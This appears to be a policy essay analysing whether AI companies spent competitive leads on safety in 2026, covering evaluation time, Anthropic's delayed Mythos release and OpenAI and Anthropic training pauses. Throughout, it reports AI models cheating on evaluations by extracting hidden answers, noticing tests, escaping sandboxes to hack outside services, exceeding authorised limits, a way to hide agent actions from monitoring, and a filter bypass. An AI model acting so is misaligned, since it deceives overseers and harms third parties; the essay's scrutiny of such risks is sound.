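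Automated tests save time, and a company can run them on every version of a model, but they can't replace a trial with people. To learn whether a model helps someone carry out dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to recruit participants, give only some of them the model, and wait while everyone attempts the task, which more computers can't speed up. Automated tests also stop being useful when a model passes nearly all of them. By early 2026 this had happened with Anthropic's tests of research ability, and the company turned partly to a survey of its own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the survey because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

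Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They lack time to design new tests, build the tools a model needs to perform at its best, or repeat a failed test. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and none of the evaluators in the table clearly had that long.

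Testing throughout training avoids part of this problem. In 2024 UK AISI was considering doing most of its work on earlier "proxy" models similar enough to the one customers would get. Relying on proxies is sensible when a model is far below any dangerous level of ability, since the last weeks of training are unlikely to raise it to that level. It becomes riskier as models approach that level, because late post-training can change what a model can do. Somebody still has to check the final version, and a longer test doesn't automatically help, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, because the developer may change the model during those 20 days.

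More time wouldn't solve every problem either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version, a version without safeguards, and access to the model's written reasoning. But METR couldn't measure the model's ability reliably because it cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden answers. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR also warned that later models might learn to hide misbehaviour, and that tests before release couldn't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems. Apollo Research (2026) reports that the reasoning of several recent models has included comments that they might be in a test. An extra month of the same tests may therefore be less useful now than in 2023, unless evaluators also get better access.

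### Lost leads or wasted ones

OpenAI's testing apparently became more hurried as its long lead disappeared. The company compressed GPT-4o's tests and launched GPT-5.2 early, both at times when it faced a strong rival. Supporters of the lead-preservation argument and sceptics both predict this pattern, so a company's behaviour once it is ahead again would be better evidence.

GPT-5 put OpenAI back in front in August 2025, and its public lead lasted 15 weeks. OpenAI gave one evaluator less than the full 20 business days. Allowing the full period would have taken one to two more weeks, at most 13% of that lead. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI also let staff use GPT-5 widely before outside tests were complete. Anthropic had a stronger reason not to extend testing of Opus 4.6, because another 17 working days for UK AISI would have used up most of the four weeks before GPT-5.4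 Pro put OpenAI in front.

OpenAI couldn't know in August that its lead would last 15 weeks. A supporter of the lead-preservation argument can fairly say that nobody had a secure lead in this period, and that a company can't relax when a new model stays on top for a median of seven weeks. Companies were also releasing models quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1, so testing each finished model for 20 days would have taken nearly all the time between the two launches.

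None of these companies had a large, secure lead, so the cases don't show companies wasting one. They are evidence against the idea that even a small lead helps. Companies that were a few weeks or months ahead gave evaluators little or no extra time, even when a longer test would have used up only a small part of the lead.

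## Anthropic's delayed release of Mythos in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, after giving UK AISI three working days to test it. Less than three weeks later, its staff were using a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic offered that model only to selected partners and released nothing comparable to the public until June. Amodei says Anthropic gave up part of its lead by waiting, and few developers have had a better claim to have used a lead for caution.

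| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and offers it to partners for cyberdefence |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public |
| 12 June | The US government restricts Fable 5, and Anthropic suspends it |
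| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Anthropic put Mythos on general release 15 weeks, or about three and a half months, after staff first used it, though Amodei's supporters and critics usually put the wait at four months. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца* reports that the release was planned for February, which is doubtful. In his October statement about the delay, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei wrote only that Anthropic first had models of this class in February, and staff didn't get even an early version until February 24.

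### Why Anthropic waited

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These abilities help attackers as well as defenders, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have them first. The company's scaling policy did not require it to hold the model back, according to a footnote in the card.

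Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the defensive programme. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and Google, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. It did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the general public, but it planned to release equally strong models more widely after developing safeguards that detect and block dangerous requests and trying them on a less capable Opus model.

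There is some evidence that Anthropic did extra safety work during the delay. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the June launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Those people could have worked on products or new models instead. Anthropic also says its own staff, outside groups and two governments spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

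The timing is a little awkward for Anthropic, though. On 2 June, the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. A week later it declared its own ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly Anthropic had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The company may have finished its tests that week, or it may have wanted to keep the launch date quiet.

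Anthropic also made the public model less useful in order to release it sooner. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Partners got the same model without the cybersecurity filters, under the name Mythos 5, while the public still didn't get the hacking abilities that had caused the delay.

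### What the partners did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

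Repairs were slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Many of the reports were recent, and some fixes probably went unannounced, so the true figure was probably somewhat higher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, still thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

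Amodei says many companies secured their systems before models with these abilities became widely available. This is plausible for the launch partners, some of which had used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April and could repair their own software. It is less plausible for the open-source projects, and the organisations that joined on 2 June had only a week before Fable 5 came out. Fable 5's release didn't end their head start over attackers, though, because the model refuses most cybersecurity requests. However, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #165* in April that unauthorised users from an online forum had got hold of Mythos.

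### How far ahead Anthropic was

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He did not say when he thought rivals had caught up.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI caught up quickly. On 30 April UK AISI published tests of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public a week earlier. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten, and no earlier model had succeeded. With so few attempts, a difference of one is almost meaningless. On a set of shorter hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview's 68.6%, though The Decoder notes that the gap was within the margin of error.

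GPT-5.5 came out just over eight weeks after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. Anthropic's internal lead was shorter, because OpenAI had GPT-5.5 by 15 April at the latest, when SecureBio began testing it eight days before launch. Anthropic was therefore at most about seven weeks ahead in cybersecurity. The lead may have been shorter still, since the version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested may have been newer than the one staff got in February.

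Some critics doubt that Anthropic had a lead. In May, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well as Mythos when its user gave it more help. UK AISI's results suggest that the lead was real but short. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, scored only 52.4% on the hacking tasks.

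Anthropic may have stayed ahead for longer in other skills. In June, weeks after GPT-5.5 went on sale, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had the best results on nearly every benchmark it ran. If GPT-5.5 never matched Mythos Preview overall, the next model that may have done so is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had ready by the end of June. Anthropic's lead would then have been up to about 18 weeks, which fits Amodei's "several-month" description. Naam's estimate that Mythos Preview put Anthropic only narrowly ahead of OpenAI suggests a shorter lead.

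Anthropic waited almost seven more weeks to release Mythos after GPT-5.5 came out. Bostrom expects a leader's pause to end when a rival catches up, but Anthropic says its safety work wasn't finished. If so, the length of the delay depended more on the state of its safeguards than on the size of its lead. The later weeks may also have protected the public less than the earlier ones, because people could already use GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking skills, though OpenAI had safeguards of its own.

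OpenAI's conduct also helps show whether danger alone explains Anthropic's delay. GPT-5.5 had about the same hacking skills as Mythos Preview, but OpenAI sold it to the public without first restricting access through a programme like Glasswing. Either OpenAI was less worried, or it trusted its safeguards more, or it felt it couldn't wait while Anthropic was ahead. Only the last explanation would support the idea that a lead makes a company more careful.

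### Scarce computing power

Mythos Preview was expensive to run. After using up their free credits, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* puts this at five times the price of Opus. Fable 5 cost less, at $10 and $50 respectively. Even at that price, Anthropic included it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and said any extension would depend on capacity.

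Anthropic may therefore have been unable to offer the public a model this large in April. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that new computing deals made the June launch possible. Anthropic agreed in April to get five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, but data centres on that scale take much longer than two months to build. The lower price suggests that Anthropic may instead have needed the time to produce a cheaper model.

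A shortage of computing power would explain why Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its subscriptions. It is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic refused to sell the model to other businesses, since a company short of capacity can charge a high price and serve only the customers who will pay it. Anthropic instead set aside up to $100 million worth of usage to give away. A shortage may explain some of the delay that would otherwise be attributed to safety, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

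### Publicity and politics

Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and Anthropic stood to gain from people thinking its model was uniquely powerful. The day before the announcement, it reported annualised revenue of $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. But Google, a direct competitor, joined the programme. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that with so many technology and security companies involved, a false claim would quickly have backfired. UK AISI's tests then confirmed that the model was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic could also have got most of the publicity by delaying for only two or three weeks.

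Relations with the government are harder to rule out as a motive. Anthropic had clashed with the Trump administration in February over military use of its models, and by May it was suing the Pentagon. Parmy Olson's column in Mint suggested that Mythos would help Amodei repair the relationship, and Mowshowitz thought in April that it was already doing so. Selling a powerful hacking tool to the public during this dispute would have been politically risky. Anthropic says it spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind an executive order on AI security. Trump signed the order on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out.

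However, officials may not have wanted everything Glasswing was doing. American agencies keep some software flaws secret to use against adversaries, and the programme was finding and fixing flaws of this kind. A company concerned only with pleasing the government might have run it differently. Still, the dates fit either motive, because a company would have waited whether it was worried about hackers or about the White House.

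### Development went on during the delay

Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos Preview heavily, and the company kept improving it. UK AISI later received a newer version, which outperformed the one it had tested before the April announcement and became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. In the meantime, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and it had Mythos 5 ready by June.

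In the system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which it describes as fitting two years of progress into one. But it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. The danger from automated AI research came from Anthropic's own use of the model, which continued throughout the delay.

### The suspension of Fable 5

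On the evening of 12 June, three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time.

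The government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its filters should have kept it from discussing, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It said that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

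Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

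Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to present the flaw as minor. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, so officials weren't worried about Anthropic alone. Anthropic objected to the order, so the 18 days were not a result of its own caution.

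### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Amodei made his October claim about the lead in reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety laws. After a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. He listed nine things it had done in the past year that seemed at odds with its warnings.

Four of these concerned growth. Anthropic had started a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and used a great deal of computing power to speed up its own AI research. Claude now led 26% of that research. Two concerned its safety policies. Anthropic had dropped a commitment to slow down on its own when it couldn't show that risks were under control, and had added a weaker framework with no binding rules on internal use. The others concerned its dealings with government and the public. It had told Congress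 that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and had said that "you can't do safety from second place". The draft bill would also have overridden many state laws, and Calvin thought it would make it far too hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

Amodei answered that the growth was ordinary business and came before his September call for a slower pace. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and admitted that Anthropic could have handled the last three matters better. He then gave a list of his own, made up of things that had cost Anthropic money or political support:

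- supporting California's SB 53 and the government's right to block dangerous models;
- filtering biology requests so strictly that some scientists complain and rivals advertise their looser rules;
- withholding Mythos;
- standing by its position in the February dispute with the government;
- backing export controls on chips to China and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control;
- publishing long reports on the risks of its models.

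Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". But he believes other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, partly in ways the public can't see. For Mythos, the obvious candidates are computing power and the government.

Both lists can be accurate because they mostly cover different things. Calvin's first four items are ways of getting further ahead in developing AI. Most of Amodei's examples lost Anthropic customers or political allies in Washington. Those are real sacrifices, but they leave its lead over other American companies largely intact. Chip controls even help preserve an American lead over China. The delay of Mythos is the only example in which Anthropic clearly gave up time in the market, and it continued the activities on Calvin's list while it waited.

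### The share of the lead

Only part of the 15 weeks counts as lead spent on caution, since any new model needs testing before launch. By 7 April, Anthropic had finished a long system card and was ready to give the model to outsiders. If it could have begun general sales that day, safety work delayed the release by nine weeks. It might have been able to launch even earlier by hurrying, which would make the delay longer. But if it didn't have enough computing power to serve the public until, say, 12 May, safety work accounts for only four weeks of the delay.

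| Delay due to safety | If the lead was 7 weeks | If the lead was 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | more than the whole lead | 50% |
| 4 weeks | 57% | 22% |

A reasonable estimate is therefore that Anthropic gave up between about a fifth of its lead and all of it, so Amodei's "significant chunk" is believable. The share would be zero if a lack of computing power had ruled out any general release before June, but this seems unlikely because Anthropic could have sold limited access at a high price. With a similar guess about routine work, OpenAI spent about a quarter of its much longer lead on GPT-4's safety. Anthropic probably gave up a larger share of its lead than OpenAI did, but fewer weeks.

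This applies only to the release. Anthropic has not claimed that it avoided using Mythos Preview to work on later models or postponed a training run that spring, so the corresponding share for development was probably close to zero.

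## The pauses of July to December 2026

Anthropic kept using and improving Mythos while withholding it from most customers. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed training, which usually uses up more of a company's lead than delaying a release does.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | Length | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | 2 weeks, by mid-August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
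| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same attack, and signs that Astra could be a dangerous hacker |
| Anthropic | Some training environments | Several weeks in summer | Its models broke into outside systems |
| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Not disclosed | Safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model reached the internet without permission |
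| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended, announced 30 November | Weak detection of misuse |

### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July an AI agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services. In response, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It later restored a safer, more limited way of running code and reviewed each job before letting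 it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI then became worried about Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release, so the government doesn't seem to have ordered the delay. But OpenAI had given no release date for Astra, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was.

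On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, it had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, but smaller runs continued, partly to check how the models behaved before the large one began. OpenAI started the large run on 28 August and released Astra in early September, but only a small group of testers could use its strongest hacking abilities.

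OpenAI probably stopped the training because of the attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that OpenAI had resumed the work by 18 August, so the two-week pause must have begun by 4 August. OpenAI didn't reach its conclusion about Astra until the evening of 6 August, though earlier test results may have contributed to the pause.

OpenAI hasn't said how much the halt cost, but Help Net Security reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Many jobs involving Astra stayed paused until engineers could move them to safer systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first. It also built a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is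 false. OpenAI will keep paying for this monitoring long after the two-week halt, so it may end up costing more than the halt itself.

### Eleven days in September

By 11 September Altman was considering a longer slowdown. At a staff meeting he discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would join, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. By then, demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

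Later that month a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, so it began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. That would mean OpenAI waited 18 days before pausing, so the date is more likely an error for 20 September.

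During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and barred internet access from frontier training. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other companies' systems.

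The pause was more than the incident required, since OpenAI could have corrected the configuration error and carried on. But OpenAI restarted quickly, and it told the public only on 23 October, three weeks later. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a review they did earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 11 days was long enough.

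OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but again gave no figure. Eleven days is about an eighth of the 12-week public lead the company had held with GPT-5.4 Pro that spring.

According to press reports at the end of September, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. Business customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions either, so OpenAI may have given up less than it seems. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, which suggests that a company doesn't need a lead to hold a model back.

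### Anthropic's November decisions

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and it then paused some of its training environments. It also announced a delay on 30 November, but Amodei says no incident caused that one.

StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reprints the announcement. Amodei writes that Anthropic decided its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. It postponed pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

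Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before the essay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reports that the company's IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the essay, accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see pretraining begin.

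A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wrote that Anthropic may just have finished pretraining one group of models and need its computing power for post-training, in which case there would have been a gap anyway. METR's discovery of three unreleased models, all trained between July and October, makes this plausible. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to keep racing, an employee would expose it. That is a good argument against an outright lie, but a company could still give safety as the reason for a gap that was partly convenient.

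Staff moves are better evidence of extra safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own. The reassigned staff would otherwise have been improving Claude's capabilities. Still, pretraining specialists are easier to spare when there is no pretraining to do, so it matters whether they return to their old teams in January.

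The hold on releases has looser terms. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and quotes Amodei on "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially. According to Freedom Bunker, the hold will last until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the hold, so customers already had new models to use at the time of the announcement.

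Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can use a new model for alignment, security and other safety work immediately. If the rule had covered the three models that METR learned of, it would have kept each one out of capabilities research for two weeks. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety, and that Amodei doesn't mention anyone checking whether staff observe the wait. METR's evaluators could probably check this if Anthropic let them read the right records. A published log would also make it much easier to believe that staff follow the rule.

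### Gemini 4 Neon

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November, when Gemini 4 Neon came out. Google says Neon ranks first on the coding agent index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. If so, Neon had passed Anthropic's best public model on that index before Amodei announced the delay.

The claim is Google's own, and it covers only programming by AI agents. A model can come first at that and still be weaker at science or finding security flaws. But losing first place in programming is particularly important, because companies use AI programming to build their next models and Anthropic earns much of its income from it.

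An unreleased Anthropic model could reverse the comparison. If Anthropic had a model as good as Neon ready on 1 October and Google finished Neon on 1 November, Anthropic would have a one-month internal lead, but Google would appear to be ahead from 18 November until Anthropic released its model. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, but their existence doesn't show whether any was better than Neon. Google may have stronger unreleased models too. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick talked of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company.

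### Incidents as the cause

All of OpenAI's pauses in training followed evidence that its models had become hard to contain or unusually good at hacking. The pauses ended when OpenAI decided that its repairs and checks were good enough, with no obvious connection to what its rivals were doing. One would expect a company to behave this way after an accident, whether or not it was ahead.

OpenAI presented the August halt in broader terms. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the company had always promised to act if models' capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He may well have been sincere, but models had been improving quickly for months before the attack, and OpenAI stopped training only after it.

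Amodei has denied that a safety or security incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred, caused Anthropic's delay. The summer's incidents could still have persuaded the company that its security was too weak. In its prospectus, Anthropic described four models getting into outside systems during tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours, after a testing partner had left internet access switched on. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These findings gave the company good reason to improve its defences before training a more valuable model, even if nobody had yet tried to steal one.

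The November delay is nevertheless the best case of voluntary restraint in the period. Anthropic postponed a more capable model before anything had gone wrong with it and without a government order. This counts against the sceptics' view that companies will delay training only after an accident.

### Whether a lead made the pauses possible

OpenAI may have had an internal lead in August, when Astra was finished or nearly finished but unavailable to customers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because Astra was impressive. A lead could have made it easier for OpenAI to pause for two weeks. But OpenAI said it paused because of its models' behaviour and abilities, and never claimed that being ahead was a reason.

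The September pause gives a small test of this explanation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI had stopped training. If OpenAI had been pausing only because it felt safely ahead, it might have restarted at once, but it stayed paused for nine more days. This suggests that security mattered more to the timing than Anthropic's release did, though the evidence is weak because OpenAI could hardly have restarted much sooner if its systems were still insecure.

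Anthropic's position in November was weaker than OpenAI's had been in August, at least in public. If it had an internal lead of three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it, and this time the delay would affect development as well as sales. If it had no internal lead, Anthropic was falling further behind for the sake of safety, as Carlsmith's developer does when it drops out of a race. In either case, the delay is a bigger concession than its length suggests. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so six weeks of progress would once have taken about 12. Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress, because it delayed only pretraining and could keep improving its existing models.

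Another of StanislavKrym's commenters thinks a lead over China may have mattered more. Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder for Chinese companies to train their models on the answers of American ones. If Chinese developers are falling behind as a result, American companies have more time to be careful. The commenter is guessing at Amodei's reasoning. Amodei mentions the narrow gaps between companies to show how much Anthropic is giving up, rather than to explain why it is able to do so.

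In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The warning shows that managers had considered this possibility and went ahead with the precautions. It doesn't prove that they expected to fall behind, because companies list even unlikely risks in such documents.

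### Whether rivals slowed down together

In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. Siegler admitted the comparison was imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement. Altman said that month that the whole industry needed shared safety standards, and that OpenAI was acting on its own in the meantime.

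The dates don't suggest an informal agreement either. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause, ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, before Anthropic's delay began, and Google released its four Gemini 4 models that autumn. While describing Meta's own delay, Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Releases are an imperfect guide to training, so Google might have slowed its training without telling anyone, but there is no sign that it did.

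A weaker form of mutual restraint is still possible. OpenAI had lost two weeks on some of its training in August and 11 days on a larger share in September, and the commenter who wrote about China thought this roughly matched what Anthropic was giving up. If so, Anthropic could delay without losing much ground to OpenAI. Anthropic may also have decided to delay while it still believed OpenAI was paused, because OpenAI disclosed its restart only three days before Anthropic filed its prospectus. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, companies can keep to a slower pace without a written agreement only if each soon notices when the other speeds up. Anthropic may have missed OpenAI's restart for three weeks, which is a long time when leads last a few months.

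Mowshowitz takes the same prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. In his reading, the company will admit outside evaluators, but the other measures have to apply across the industry. Anthropic's decision to postpone one training run to improve security suggests how far it will go alone. The delay doesn't quite contradict his reading, because holding down the growth of capabilities year after year would be a much larger step.

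### Share listings and lost revenue

According to Siegler, cynics in August suspected that companies were trying to keep out competitors, cut spending before selling shares, or cope with a lack of computing power. OpenAI was short of capacity by September, and a training pause may have freed some chips for customers. But a company mainly trying to save computing power would hardly have added 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors.

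Saving money is a poor explanation for Anthropic's delay. The company has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, and it owes this whether or not it is training a model. It also was not short of cash. Mowshowitz puts its holdings at $131 billion before the listing, which raised another $81 billion.

Publicity more plausibly explains the announcement than the delay. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. Investors could read about the delay before the listing as one of the risks to the business, and the public later heard about it as an example of responsibility. If Anthropic had postponed training mainly to look good, it could have advertised the delay in October.

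Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's essay, but nobody can say how much of the rise was a response to the delay. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, an index provider, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. Funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares.

The delay could still cost Anthropic a lot. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the second. If the delay set all of that growth back six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been. This is close to the worst case, because customers can keep buying the current models. But more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Fable 5.2 reaches that age in May 2027, so a hold on new releases might cost little this winter but much more if it lasted until the summer.

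## Whether written promises to slow down have held

Years before the pauses of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made the kind of written promises about slowing down that Saunders recommends. Both companies later rewrote these promises, and the newer versions commit them to less when a rival is close.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It planned to settle the details case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

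OpenAI's promise covers what it would do when behind, and is meant to give the leader time. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader can make its system completely safe if the follower has no enmity towards it. OpenAI offered to be that kind of follower, but its offer would have helped a careful leader much less if a third company was also close behind.

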